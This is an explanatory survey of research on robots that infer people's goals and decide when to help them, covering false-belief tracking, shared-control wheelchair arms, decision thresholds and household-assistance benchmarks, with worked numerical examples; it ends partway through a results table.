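To recognize that someone is reaching for the wrong box, a robot also needs a record of what the person has seen, because the hand's path and the box's affordances won't reveal the mistake. *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots* (Breazeal, Gray and Berlin, 2009) describes Leonardo, a humanoid robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that was given such a record.

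Leonardo runs two copies of the program that keeps track of objects. One copy gets everything the robot's sensors detect. The other gets only what the person could have seen, based on where the person was, which way their head was turned and what blocked their view. When the person leaves the room, the second copy stops updating. If someone moves an object while the person is away, the two copies will have different locations for it, and the location in the second copy will match the person's false belief.

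In one task, the person watches someone lock cookies in one box and chips in another. While the person is away, an experimenter swaps the contents. The person comes back and tries to open the box that used to hold the cookies. Leonardo then works in two stages:

1. It infers the goal using the record of what the person believes. In that record, the box contains cookies, so the person must want cookies.
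2. It plans its help using the record of where things really are, which shows that the cookies are in the other box.

Leonardo's hands were too clumsy to pass anything over, so it had a control panel that opened two small boxes near the person, one with cookies and one with chips. In this task, it opened the one with cookies. In a version without the panel, it pointed to the box where the cookies now were.

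In a harder task, two people tried to open the same box. One had missed the swap and wanted what the box used to contain, while the other had seen the swap and wanted what was in it now. Leonardo kept a separate record for each person and opened the right small box for both. Without the panel, it pointed only for the mistaken person and did nothing for the other, who was already at the right box.

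Breazeal and colleagues gave the same tasks to 20 adults, who could hand over a matching snack or use gestures but could not talk. When the person had missed the swap, 14 of them handed over the right snack and 3 the wrong one. Some said it was hard to remember where everything was and who had seen what. Leonardo responded helpfully in every task where the person needed help. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a computer doesn't forget where things are, and the researchers had already programmed in the ways a person might get a snack. Ten motion-capture cameras also tracked reflective markers on the objects and on the people's headbands and gloves, so the robot avoided most of the difficulty of seeing.

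The tasks closely resemble the experiment in which an 18-month-old helps a man who didn't see his toy caterpillar being moved. Leonardo shows that a separate record of someone's beliefs is enough to produce the right help, but not that toddlers keep such a record. A later version of the experiment, with a third box, suggests one way toddlers and the robot may differ. When the man tugged at this box, which had never held the caterpillar, children tended to lead him to the caterpillar. A robot with Leonardo's design would presumably help him open the box, because nothing in its record of his beliefs connects that box with the toy.

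### Learning from its own actions

The psychologist Andrew Meltzoff proposed in his "Like-Me" hypothesis that children learn the effects of their own actions and use this knowledge to understand what others are trying to do. In 2015, Meltzoff and computer scientists at the University of Washington turned the hypothesis into a program that lets a robot interpret people through its own experience. In *A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning*, Chung, Friesen and colleagues tested the program on a robot arm and in simulations.

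The arm worked with three toys: a pear, a lemon and a roast chicken. It could carry or push a toy to the left side of the table, to the right side or off the table. It tried each action ten times from each starting position and learned how often each one worked. When a person moved a toy, the robot used these probabilities to infer where the person wanted it. It was right for all 12 combinations of toy and movement that the researchers tried.

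The robot then chose whichever of its own actions was most likely to get the toy there. A person's best method may not be the robot's. Based on the probabilities the robot had learned, copying someone who picked up the pear would have worked 22.5% of the time on average. The robot was better at pushing the pear, and choosing its own best action raised the expected success rate to 67.5%.

If the robot's best action had less than a 50% chance of working, it asked the person to do it. Assuming the person always succeeded, this raised the expected success rate for the pear to between 72.5% and 82.5%. It made no difference for the lemon or the chicken. The rule depends on how likely the robot is to succeed, not on how sure it is of the goal. A robot could be certain that someone wants the pear moved to the left and still ask for help because it is likely to drop it. It could also misread the goal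 and carry out the wrong action without asking for help, if that action was easy for it.

The arm imitated people who had succeeded, so this experiment tests goal inference and choice of action but not the decision to help. The simulations are more directly about infants. Twelve-month-olds turn to follow the gaze of a blindfolded adult as if the adult could see, but most stop doing so after wearing an opaque blindfold themselves. Chung and colleagues simulated 60 learners and gave 20 of them experience with a blindfold. Only those 20 stopped following a blindfolded adult's head movements.

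The simulation therefore reproduces the effect of experience. The researchers gave each learner only 15 training examples to mimic infants' inexperience, and the learners would have performed almost perfectly with more. The simulated scores resembled the infants' partly because of this choice, so the difference between the groups is better evidence than that resemblance.

However, having done an action themselves isn't always enough for toddlers to do it for someone else. The 14-month-olds who failed to open the cabinet for the man with full hands had just opened it themselves to get toys.

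### Do toddlers work this way?

If a robot finishes pushing someone's toy car because a predicted movement is late, sympathy isn't necessary for that behaviour. Imre and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from Baxter, arguing that early helping may come from basic processes for controlling movement, without deliberate thought.

But as Baraglia acknowledges, the robot results cannot prove that infants help in order to reduce prediction error. The usual control condition wouldn't settle the question either. A man who throws his marker down creates no expectation that he will grasp it, so this kind of program could also ignore the marker.

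The pattern of mistakes is more informative, and it counts against the 2014 program as a model of toddlers. Toddlers first help with out-of-reach objects, and they almost always hand over what they pick up. The program has trouble with these tasks because it stops once it has grasped the object. Opening a closed cabinet is harder for toddlers, but it is easy for the program if its training included opening the cabinet as the next act. A program that predicted states instead of acts might hand objects over as toddlers do, but Baraglia and colleagues hadn't tested that.

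The programs also leave the motive for helping largely unexplained. Leonardo helps because its programmers made helping its goal, and Baxter helps because its programmers wrote a rule that it should act when a hand stalls. Imre and colleagues suggest how a similar rule might work in the brain. When people watch an action, they may predict its result and be ready to bring it about themselves. The prefrontal cortex, a region involved in self-control, normally holds them back. Imre and colleagues propose that this restraint is still weak in infants, so the predicted result easily becomes the child's own goal.

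That would explain why people don't act on every outcome they imagine, which the goal-slippage account leaves unexplained. However, Baxter doesn't test the proposal, because only a few lines of code and a timer hold the robot back. The researchers left a more realistic model of the brain for later work. Like goal slippage, the proposal doesn't explain why toddlers help some people more than others.

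Researchers have continued to build robots that learn by reducing prediction errors. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023) reviews this work, including robots based on active inference, a theory that perception and action both serve to reduce these errors. It calls active inference promising but notes that each of these projects still covers only a particular part of development.

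Breazeal and colleagues proposed giving the same tasks to robots and to children too young to talk. The comparison would be most useful if it included the scenes that toddlers get wrong. If a program returned the marker, failed at the cabinet, and later learned to open it after the kinds of experience that help toddlers, it would be a much stronger candidate explanation of how toddlers help than a program that succeeded at everything.

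## Steering a robot arm together with its user

The robots Leonardo, Baxter and iCub used their own arms to help people. A robot arm on a wheelchair is both the helper and the tool that the user is trying to control, so it has to infer the user's goal from the same clumsy commands it is supposed to improve.

Those commands are clumsy partly because a joystick user has to keep switching modes to reach all of the arm's movements. In *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users*, Styler, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave 12 wheelchair users an arm with four joystick modes. The first moved the hand horizontally, and the second raised, lowered and rolled it. The third tilted and turned the wrist, and the fourth worked the gripper. One participant said that the first mode felt natural, like driving the wheelchair, but that "the wrist ones are really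 hard".

Opening a cabinet requires several of these modes because the door swings in an arc, so the robot's hand has to move and turn at the same time. Several participants pulled without turning the wrist, and the door bounced back. With the joystick alone, participants opened the cabinet within five minutes in only 39% of attempts.

Some people who need a robot arm cannot use an ordinary joystick, so they may steer with their chin or by sipping and puffing on a tube. EDAN, a wheelchair robot that Hagengruber, Quere and colleagues (2025) describe in *An assistive robot that enables people with amyotrophia*, picks up electrical signals from muscles too weak to move a limb. Its users press a switch with their head to choose whether those signals control the arm, the wheelchair or a tablet. The review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025)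 reports that such signals carry little information, are noisy and tire the user, and concludes that purely manual control is often slow and impractical.

### Inferring the goal from a crooked path

People usually take a fairly direct route to what they want. If the hand has gone far out of its way for the bowl but hardly at all for the cup, the user probably wants the cup. A common formula turns this into a probability:

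P(goal | path) ∝ P(goal) × e^(−βd)

P(goal) is the prior, meaning how likely the goal was before the hand moved. The distance d is how much longer the path is than the best path to that goal. The number β sets how strongly a detour counts against a goal. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still need rescaling to add up to 1.

The program finds d for each object by adding the distance the hand has travelled to the shortest remaining distance to the object, then subtracting the shortest distance from the hand's starting point to the object. Suppose a cup and a bowl both stand 40 centimetres from where the hand began. The hand has travelled 20 centimetres and is now 22 centimetres from the cup and 30 from the bowl, so d is 2 for the cup and 10 for the bowl.

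If the two objects have equal priors and β is 0.2, the cup scores e^(−0.4), or 0.67, and the bowl scores e^(−2), or 0.14. Rescaling the scores to sum to 1 gives the cup a probability of 83%. If β is 0.05, the scores are 0.90 and 0.61, and the same path gives the cup a probability of only 60%.

β should be high for a user with a steady hand, who seldom makes a detour without a reason, and low for someone whose hand shakes or drifts, who might easily stray 8 centimetres on the way to either object. With the low β, the robot would need a difference of 32 centimetres between the two detours, instead of 8, to become 83% sure of the user's goal. On a small table, the user may finish reaching before the difference gets that large, so the robot gets the least evidence about the goals of the people who most need it to understand them.

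Using a high β for everyone would only make the robot overconfident. It would assign a probability of 83% to a goal when the evidence justifies 60%, and a tremor in the wrong direction could make it infer that the user wants the bowl. A designer could instead estimate β from practice reaches to objects the user has named. The estimate might still need to change during the day as the user tires.

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) generalises the formula by replacing distance with a cost function, which a designer can define in other ways or learn from watching people steer. It also bases the probabilities on the user's commands and leaves out the robot's contribution to the movement. If the robot nudges the hand towards the cup and then counts that movement as evidence, the cup's probability will rise without any new information from the user.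 The simpler version measures the hand's actual path, so it is safe to use only until the robot starts to help.

### Mixing two commands

Once the robot has a likely goal, it can work out how it would move there by itself. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, describe assistance as a mixture of that movement and the user's command:

movement = (1 − α) × user's command + α × robot's command

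The blending weight α is the robot's share of the final movement. If α is 0.3 and the user steers the hand forward at 10 centimetres a second while the robot steers it left at the same speed, the hand moves forward at 7 centimetres a second and left at 3. The user has full control when α is 0, and the joystick has no effect on the movement when α is 1.

The robot's share of control usually grows with its confidence about the user's goal. Dragan and Srinivasa concluded from a user study that it should also depend on the particular user and on how far the robot can rely on that user's commands. Another option is to let people choose the share themselves. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) gave participants a dial that changed α.

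Confidence is hard to measure, so some systems use distance instead. In one version that Javdani and colleagues tested, confidence is zero beyond a set distance from the nearest object and rises steadily as the hand gets closer. With a limit of 20 centimetres, for example, confidence is zero at 25 centimetres and one half at 10. This method is simple, but help starts only after the user has brought the hand most of the way. The system may also steer the hand towards the bowl when it passes the bowl on its way to the cup. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) describes a controller that instead adjusts its help gradually from the start of the task and responds when the user's intention changes.

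Blending can also fail when the robot has the right goal. Suppose a bottle stands in front of the cup. The user steers left around it while the robot plans to go right, and α is 0.5. Either route would work, but their average leads straight into the bottle.

### Helping before the goal is clear

Blending usually supports only the most likely goal, so the robot has to wait until one goal stands out. Hindsight optimization, the method that Javdani and colleagues propose, considers all the goals together. For each movement the robot could make, it estimates the remaining cost for each goal, multiplies that by the goal's probability and adds up the results. It then chooses the movement with the lowest total, which is the expected cost:

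expected cost of a movement = sum over all goals of P(goal) × cost still to come for that goal

Suppose the cup is ahead and to the left, and the bowl is ahead and to the right. The score for the next movement is the number of centimetres the hand will still have to travel after it, so a lower score is better.

| Next movement | Left to go if the goal is the cup | Left to go if it is the bowl | Expected cost, cup at 60% | Expected cost, cup at 83% |
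|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 20 cm | 20 cm | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Veer left | 18 cm | 26 cm | 21.2 | 19.4 |
| Veer right | 26 cm | 18 cm | 22.8 | 24.6 |

The steady user's path implies an 83% chance that they want the cup, so the robot veers left. The shaky user's path implies only a 60% chance, so the robot goes straight ahead, which brings the hand closer to both objects. It would start to veer left only if that chance passed 75%. The shaky user therefore gets useful help even though it is still unclear which object they want.

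This works only when a single movement serves several goals. If the hand is directly between the cup and the bowl, moving towards one means moving away from the other, and the robot has to rely on the user. Javdani and colleagues also penalize the robot for departing from the user's command, which limits how much it does on its own.

The method is named after a shortcut: the program plans as if it will learn the user's goal immediately after the next movement. Finding the best movement would require considering every way the user's later commands might change the probabilities, which takes too much computing. Because of this shortcut, the program never moves just to gather information, for example by heading for the bowl to see whether the user objects. This is reasonable when the user is steering all the time and supplies new evidence anyway.

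Javdani and colleagues compared hindsight optimization with blending in a study of ten people, all with some experience in robotics. They used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup once with each system, and half used blending first. Participants finished significantly faster and gave significantly less joystick input with hindsight optimization.

Participants did not like hindsight optimization better than blending. On a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimization), their average answer was 2.9. When rating how much they would like to use each system, they gave blending 4.9 out of 7 and hindsight optimization 4.1. Neither result was statistically significant, but with ten people, only a strong preference would have been. Participants also felt more in control with blending, and one complained that hindsight optimization seemed to have a mind of its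 own.

The comparison probably overstates hindsight optimization's advantage in speed. The blending system used the distance rule, so it gave no help at the start of a reach, while hindsight optimization helped immediately. Blending with a better measure of confidence might have narrowed the gap. The participants could also steer in all three directions without changing modes, which many wheelchair users cannot do.

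In the recordings, people adapted to the help in different ways. One participant who liked hindsight optimization never steered along one of the three axes, because the robot always moved the right way along it. Some who preferred blending pushed against the robot. The program assumes that people steer as if nobody were helping, so both habits could make its estimate of the user's goal wrong. A user who lets go because the robot is doing well provides no new evidence about the goal, and one who pushes back may be objecting to the route rather than the goal.

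### When the user misjudges the controls

The β formula counts every detour as random error, but some errors follow a pattern. Wheelchair users in the study by Styler and colleagues found that the robot's wrist did not move the way they expected from using their own hands. A person who expects the wrist to turn the other way will make the same mistake every time.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that people act sensibly on a mistaken idea of how the device responds. Suppose a user thinks that a push on the joystick will move the hand 5 centimetres, when in fact it moves 10. The user pushes, expecting a 5-centimetre move, and the hand goes too far and knocks over a cup. If the robot knew what the user expected, it could move the hand 5 centimetres instead.

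The method has three stages:

1. The user attempts several tasks whose goals the program knows. The program looks for a set of physical rules under which the user's actions would have been close to the best ones available.
2. During later tasks, it uses those rules to work out where the user expects each command to take the device.
3. It then chooses the command that will take the device there under the real rules.

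The first stage needs more than one task, because with only one, the user's expectation that every command leads straight to the target could explain everything they did. After that stage, the program no longer needs the final goal, because it infers only the next position the user wants. It could help with an object missing from its list, unlike a program that has to choose between the cup and the bowl.

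Reddy and colleagues tested the method with 12 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Without help, players often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity. The program found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. With help based on those slower rules, they succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less.

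Players' average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7. Their agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, which could be due to chance. The contrast makes sense because the program often replaces the player's action to carry out the intention behind it.

However, the spacecraft also flew 30% more slowly on average when players had help. A slower craft is probably easier for anyone to land, so some of the improvement may not depend on correctly inferring what each player believed. Giving every player the same slowdown would be a useful comparison. The method also assumes that the user's mistaken idea doesn't change, although people learn with practice. In tasks with continuous movement, like this game, the program described the player's idea of the physics with at most seven numbers. A robot arm in a cluttered kitchen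 might need many more.

The method cannot remove a tremor, because random shaking doesn't reveal a consistent expectation. It might help someone whose weak wrist always pulls the joystick to the right. The program would wrongly treat the pull as a misunderstanding of the joystick, but the correction would be much the same.

### Adding what the camera sees

A person moves a jar of pasta towards a laptop and a cooking pot. The laptop is closer, so a program that goes by distance will choose it, even though the person probably wants to pour the pasta into the pot. Liu, Shah and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Casper* to argue that a robot needs some common sense about what people do with objects. Their robot gets this from a vision-language model, a program trained on images and text that can answer questions about a picture.

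Casper runs on a wheeled robot with two arms. While the user steers, it works in the background:

1. It asks the model which objects are in view and what the robot could do with each. If the gripper is empty, for example, the list should not include putting something down.
2. It shows the model recent camera images, with the gripper highlighted and an arrow marking its movement, and asks which action on the list the user intends.
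3. It asks the second question several times. If too few of the answers agree, it says nothing and tries again later.
4. If enough answers agree, it announces its guess, and the user accepts or rejects it by pressing a key.
5. If the user accepts, the robot carries out the action by itself, using ready-made skills such as picking up, pouring and pressing a button. It then returns control to the user.

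Thirteen able-bodied people used Casper and three other systems for three tasks, each of which took several steps.

| System | Average success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 76.4% | 256 seconds |
| Inference from distance to the objects | 40.3% | 248 seconds |
| Bayesian inference from changes in distance | 45.0% | 253 seconds |
| Casper | 88.9% | 219 seconds |

The two older inference methods did much worse than no help at all. They used the same ready-made skills as Casper, and Casper selected the skill for them, so they only had to choose the object. They often chose the wrong one, and users then had to correct the mistake. Casper's advantage over those two methods must therefore come mostly from its better guesses. Its smaller advantage over manual control could also come from the skills, because pouring pasta with a joystick is difficult even when the user knows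 where it should go.

Asking the model the same question several times reduced wrong guesses in tests on recorded steering, but it is an imperfect check because the model can repeat the same mistake. Casper's accuracy improved with longer recordings up to about 100 time steps, then levelled off.

This kind of common sense belongs in the prior of the β formula. *Utilizing Vision-Language Models as Action Models for Intent Recognition and Assistance* (Contreras, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that would use language models to rate how relevant each object is to the user's task, add these ratings to what it infers from movement, and act once its combined belief passes a threshold. The proposal does not yet include tests with users.

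A good prior would help the shaky user most. Suppose the gripper is holding a teabag, so the robot starts with an 80% probability that the user is reaching for the cup and 20% for the bowl. The path that previously gave the cup a probability of 60% now gives it 86%.

But suppose the user wants to put the teabag in the bowl, and the path favours the bowl by the same 8 centimetres. The robot gives the bowl a probability of 55% for the steady user but only 27% for the shaky user, for whom it still rates the cup as more likely. A person whose movements are hard to read will therefore have more trouble getting the robot to recognise an unusual goal. Casper's request for confirmation limits the harm from a wrong guess, provided the user can easily say no.

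Users can correct a robot's guess about what they want sooner if they know what the guess is. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) describes a study in which 25 people steered a robot arm with a joystick. The arm inferred which object they wanted from the joystick input and a camera on its hand. The researchers varied how the robot presented its guesses, using visual displays or sounds, and kept the inference method the same.

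Several newer systems replace the ready-made skills with a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. In *I See What You Want* (2026), one model uses observations of what the operator has done so far to describe the current action and the larger task in words. The task description becomes the instruction for another model, which continues the task, so the operator never has to state the goal.

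*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lets the user say what they want instead. The robot moves towards the object by itself, then gives the user more control just before it grasps or releases something, because these models often fail at those points. It treats the joystick command as imperfect evidence of the user's intended movement and looks for a movement that fits both the command and what the model has learned. In a test with a drawer and a toy grape, this gave shorter paths than the simple blending formula, which can work badly when the model produces several possible movements.

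Seventeen able-bodied beginners used Assistron for five small jobs, such as opening a drawer and putting a pen in a cup. They completed 91.3% of the jobs, compared with 96.3% using the joystick alone and 13.7% when they could only give the robot spoken instructions. Assistron was slightly slower than the joystick, at 325 seconds compared with 306, but people had to steer or speak for only about 183 of the 325 seconds, and they reported less mental and physical effort.

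Song and colleagues found that people who were slowest with the joystick saved the most time with Assistron. Part of this pattern is automatic, because the time saved is the joystick time minus the Assistron time, so anyone who happened to have a slow joystick run will tend to show a larger saving. The result is therefore less encouraging for disabled users than it sounds.

The way Assistron divides the work may also suit its able-bodied testers better than its intended users. It leaves precise movements to the user, and these were among the hardest for the wheelchair users Styler and colleagues tested.

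### Trials with disabled users

In Styler and colleagues' system, the user steers the arm roughly towards an object, and the robot uses a camera on its wrist to look for a printed tag there. When a circle appears over the tag on a touchscreen, the user taps it and the robot does the precise part of the task. Because the user picks out the object, the robot mostly doesn't have to infer the goal. But someone has to put a tag on every object, and the user must be able to tap a screen.

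All 12 participants used power wheelchairs, but their difficulty using their arms and hands ranged from none measured to severe. On one visit they got a cup from a cabinet, filled it and brought it to their face. On another they measured out popcorn and put it in a microwave. They completed most steps successfully more than 90% of the time, with or without help. The table shows the exceptions.

| Step | Success with joystick alone | Success with robot's help |
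|---|---|---|
| Open the cabinet | 39% | Over 90% |
| Pour kernels into the jug | 78% | Over 90% |
| Grasp the jug's lid | 65% | 88% |
| Put the lid on the jug | 57% | 67% |
| Open the microwave | Over 90% | 83% |

The largest gain was on the cabinet, which requires the user to move and turn the hand at the same time. The help did worse only on the microwave step. Some participants interrupted the robot while it was lining up with the button, and in one case bright sunlight made the tag hard to detect.

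Participants also found the work less demanding with help. On a workload scale from 0 to 100, the median was 23 with help and 40 without it for the drink, and 25 with help and 50 without it for the popcorn. Only six of the 12 participants preferred the assisted system. They always used that system first, so they had more practice by the time they used the joystick alone, but they may also have been more tired. The researchers had already changed an earlier version of the study because its single six-hour session exhausted people.

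Hagengruber and colleagues worked with three people who have amyotrophia, or muscle wasting. Two had no useful movement left in their limbs and steered EDAN entirely with muscle signals and the head switch. The third used a joystick for two directions and muscle signals for up and down.

EDAN helps by restricting the arm to movements that suit the task. To open a drawer, for example, the user only has to push forward, and the program turns the hand to line up with the handle. The user still decides how far to open the drawer. If the arm runs out of room, the wheelchair rolls back by itself. EDAN chooses which task to support based partly on the distance between its hand and nearby objects.

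After four or five practical sessions, two of the three participants took a mug from a drawer, poured water into it and drank, in one sequence. One took 9 minutes 20 seconds and the other 7 minutes 48 seconds. They spent about 30% of that time using the tablet or moving between tasks. The third participant performed the tasks separately but could not attempt the full sequence because no qualified caregiver was available to move them into the wheelchair.

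The study did not test people without EDAN's help, so it cannot show how much the help contributed. But it shows that people who can barely move can control a robot arm through a long, useful task, which an experiment with able-bodied volunteers could not establish.

A small experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared how people steered a robot arm with and without help. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that four people used a cap that records brain activity to move four blocks with the arm. A camera-based program inferred what they were trying to do and helped. All four were faster with it. One of them, a man paralysed from the waist down, finished in about six and a half minutes with help and could not finish without it. Because his paralysis affected his legs and the other three had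 no motor impairment, the experiment is better evidence about steering by brain signals than about people who cannot use their arms.

Disabled users can also be expert operators. *SAPS* (2026) includes a case study of a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia who works large joysticks with his shoulders and had a lot of experience with robot arms from earlier research. When he steered the arm himself, he reported about half the workload that other participants did, and he preferred this to sharing control with a vision-language-action model. His β might well be higher than that of an able-bodied beginner, so a robot should set β based on how a person steers rather than on a diagnosis.

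Most of these trials took place in laboratories over a few sessions. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes a longer trial in which participants used wearable muscle sensors to control a mobile robot in their homes. They used it repeatedly for everyday tasks, including some they chose themselves. Its researchers point out that failures in a laboratory have minor consequences. At home, a dropped mug may stay on the floor until somebody picks it up.

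## Deciding whether and when to step in

Someone who steers a robot arm with a joystick has already accepted its help, but a robot that watches a person move around a kitchen has to decide whether to step in. When a man opens a cupboard, the robot could fetch him a plate, keep watching or leave him alone. If it fetches the plate too soon, it may get in his way, because he may want something else, but once he has the plate in his hand, it is too late to help.

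### The help threshold

Suppose the robot has a guess about the person's goal, and the probability that the guess is right is p. Help towards the right goal saves the person an amount b. Help towards the wrong goal costs them an amount c, for example because they have to put the plate back. Acting is better than doing nothing if the expected saving is larger than the expected loss:

p × b > (1 − p) × c

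Solving for p gives:

p > c / (b + c)

The right-hand side is the help threshold, which is how sure the robot must be of the goal before it should act. If right help saves 10 seconds and wrong help wastes 30, the threshold is 30/40, or 0.75. At p = 0.7, the robot should hold back, because acting would save the person 7 seconds on average but waste 9.

The threshold for helping depends only on the ratio of c, the harm done by a mistake, to b, the benefit of a success. It is 0.5 if the two are equal and 0.9 if the harm is nine times the benefit. A toddler who hands a man a marker he doesn't want barely inconveniences him, so the threshold is close to zero and helping within about five seconds isn't rash. A robot about to pour boiling water should be nearly certain that its help is wanted, because a mistake could burn someone.

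The formula can also be used to calculate what ratio of losses to savings would justify a given limit. For example, the limit of 0.6 in the 2014 program by Baraglia and colleagues makes sense if a mistake loses 1.5 times what a success saves.

Eric Horvitz applied this reasoning to office software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His program read a user's email, estimated whether the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and then did nothing, asked, or went ahead. Suppose a question takes 3 seconds of the person's time, and the robot does nothing if the answer is no. With the same b and c as before, the robot should do nothing if p is below 0.3, ask if p is between 0.3 and 0.9, and act without asking if p is higher. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) covers longer tasks, in which the helper chooses a series of actions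 without being told the person's goal.

### What another second of watching is worth

The threshold is based on comparing acting now with not acting at all. The robot can also watch for another second and then decide. Waiting usually makes the person's goal clearer, but the robot's help then saves less because the person has continued with the task.

Suppose the person wants either a cup or a bowl, and the robot gives the cup a probability of 80%. Fetching the cup now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2 seconds on average. In one second's time, right help will save only 9 seconds, but the robot will have seen another movement. Say there is a 75% chance that this movement will raise the cup's probability to 95%, and a 25% chance that it will lower it to 35%. (The two outcomes have to average 80%. If the robot expected its estimate to rise, it should have raised it already.)

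If the probability rises, fetching the cup is worth 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 30, or about 7 seconds. If it falls, the robot does nothing because neither object is likely enough. Waiting is worth 0.75 × 7, or about 5 seconds, while acting now is worth only 2, so the robot should wait even though 80% is already above the threshold.

Waiting helps because it gives the robot a chance to avoid a mistake, so it is worth less as the robot becomes more certain. When the robot is 98% certain, acting immediately is worth 9.2 seconds. Watching for another second can't improve on that, because acting then would be worth only 9 seconds even if the robot were completely certain.

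The confidence threshold also rises as the time that help would save shrinks. The robot needs to be 86% sure when the right help would save 5 seconds, and 97% sure when it would save only 1 second. If a person's movements reveal their goal slowly, the robot's confidence may stay below the rising threshold until the task is over. When someone is stuck, however, waiting doesn't make help less useful. A man who can't reach his marker loses five seconds if the robot waits that long, but he still needs the marker just as much.

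### Help that suits several goals

In *Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2020), a program helps a simulated person called Alice with housework. It first watches Alice do a task once, such as putting two plates and a wine glass on the dinner table. It then joins her in a different home, where she has the same goal, and tries to help her finish in as few steps as possible.

The program usually inferred Alice's goals correctly from the demonstration. It found 96% of the items in those goals, and 85% of the items it listed were correct. When the researchers gave a capable helper a random goal instead, the helper got in Alice's way.

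They measured help by its speed-up:

speed-up = steps Alice needs alone ÷ steps needed with help − 1

A speed-up of 0 means the help made no difference, and a speed-up of 1 means it halved the number of steps. If the helper slows Alice down, the speed-up is negative.

A helper that watches a complete demonstration first avoids most of the problem of deciding when to step in. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced a harder version of the task, Online Watch-And-Help, in which the helper sees no demonstration and must work out the goal while the person is already pursuing it. Loading the dishwasher alone covers 315 different goals, depending on which items go in and how many.

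NOPA, the researchers' program, keeps 20 guesses about the goal, each with a prediction of the person's next moves. When the person does something that a guess did not predict, the program drops that guess. It draws 20 new ones when none are left or when its predictions run out after 15 steps. It then considers subtasks, such as putting one plate on the kitchen table, and gives each a value:

value = share of guesses that include the subtask × steps it would save the person − steps it would take the helper − a penalty for disturbing the home

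Suppose the person would need 30 steps to get a plate onto the table and the helper would need 10, so help would save 20 steps. If 18 of the 20 guesses include the plate, fetching it has a value of 0.9 × 20 − 10, or 8, before the penalty. If only 8 guesses include a wine glass that is just as far away, fetching the glass has a value of 0.4 × 20 − 10, or −2. The helper therefore fetches the plate and leaves the glass. Leaving everything in place has a value of zero, so the helper stays idle until some subtask has a value above zero.

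A helper can do something useful before it knows the whole goal. In one example, a person has picked up two forks and is probably setting a table, but it could be either the kitchen table or the coffee table. The helper hands over two plates, which is useful in both cases. If it later learns that nobody needs an object it has picked up, it puts the object back.

In NOPA's formula, the penalty for a mistake is the helper's own effort plus some untidiness. It leaves out the time a person spends undoing the mistake and any annoyance it causes them. That may be fine when a robot is moving plates, but the same formula would make it too likely to give medicine or turn on a stove.

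Puig and colleagues tested NOPA on 100 tasks in simulated apartments. It saved more steps than any of the alternatives, including a helper that acted only on its single most likely guess. A helper that knew the goal from the start achieved a speed-up of 1.29, which means finishing in about 44% of the steps. Ten people then replaced the simulated person in some of the tasks. NOPA again did better than the alternatives, and its speed-up did not differ significantly from that with the simulated person.

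Language models can now guess the person's goal. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) combined several language models with NOPA's method of choosing subtasks. They also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by rewarding it for guesses that would make the person's observed actions likely, so nobody had to label the training examples with the real goal.

| Source of the guesses about the goal | Average speed-up |
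|---|---|
| Random goal | −2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 19.1% |

A speed-up of 19.1% means about 16% fewer steps. These figures aren't comparable with the 1.29 above because the set-up was different. The test had too few tasks (16) to rank the best two models. In a further experiment, 12 students took the role of the person being helped. The speed-up was 19.7% with the trained model and 23.4% with Gemini-3-Flash, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The untrained model slowed the students down on two of the four tasks.

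Much of the speed-up came from keeping several guesses open. When the researchers allowed the trained model only one guess at a time, the speed-up fell to 10.3%. When they trained the model without rewarding it for keeping several guesses open, the speed-up fell to 5.2% because the model became overconfident too early.

A helper can also switch goals too readily. In a simpler game on a grid, where the person wants to bring two coloured blocks together, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash gave no speed-up. Their guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning round and never picked up a block in time. The trained models gave speed-ups of 23% to 24.5%. The simple threshold does not account for the time lost when a helper switches goals.

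*Smart Help* (2024) points out that Watch-And-Help and NOPA give the helper and the person the same abilities. The person could always finish alone, just more slowly. These tests therefore measure how much time a helper saves, but not whether it notices that someone is stuck.

### Robots that hardly ever act

*MindHelper* tests whether a robot notices such problems. It builds on MindPower, a set of 590 examples in which a model watches a complete video and then proposes help. In MindHelper, events in a simulated home unfold as the robot watches, and its actions change what happens next. The robot should act only when someone's false belief, or a step they keep failing at, is holding them up.

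The table shows results for four existing models and for MindClaw, the system that the researchers built for the test.

| System | Tasks completed | Stepped in at the right time when someone needed help | Stayed silent when nobody needed help | Average of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.80% | 10.59% | 99.51% | 55.05% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.25% | 0% | 86.61% | 43.31% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0% | 12.05% | 94.27% | 53.16% |
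| OneThinker | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50.00% |
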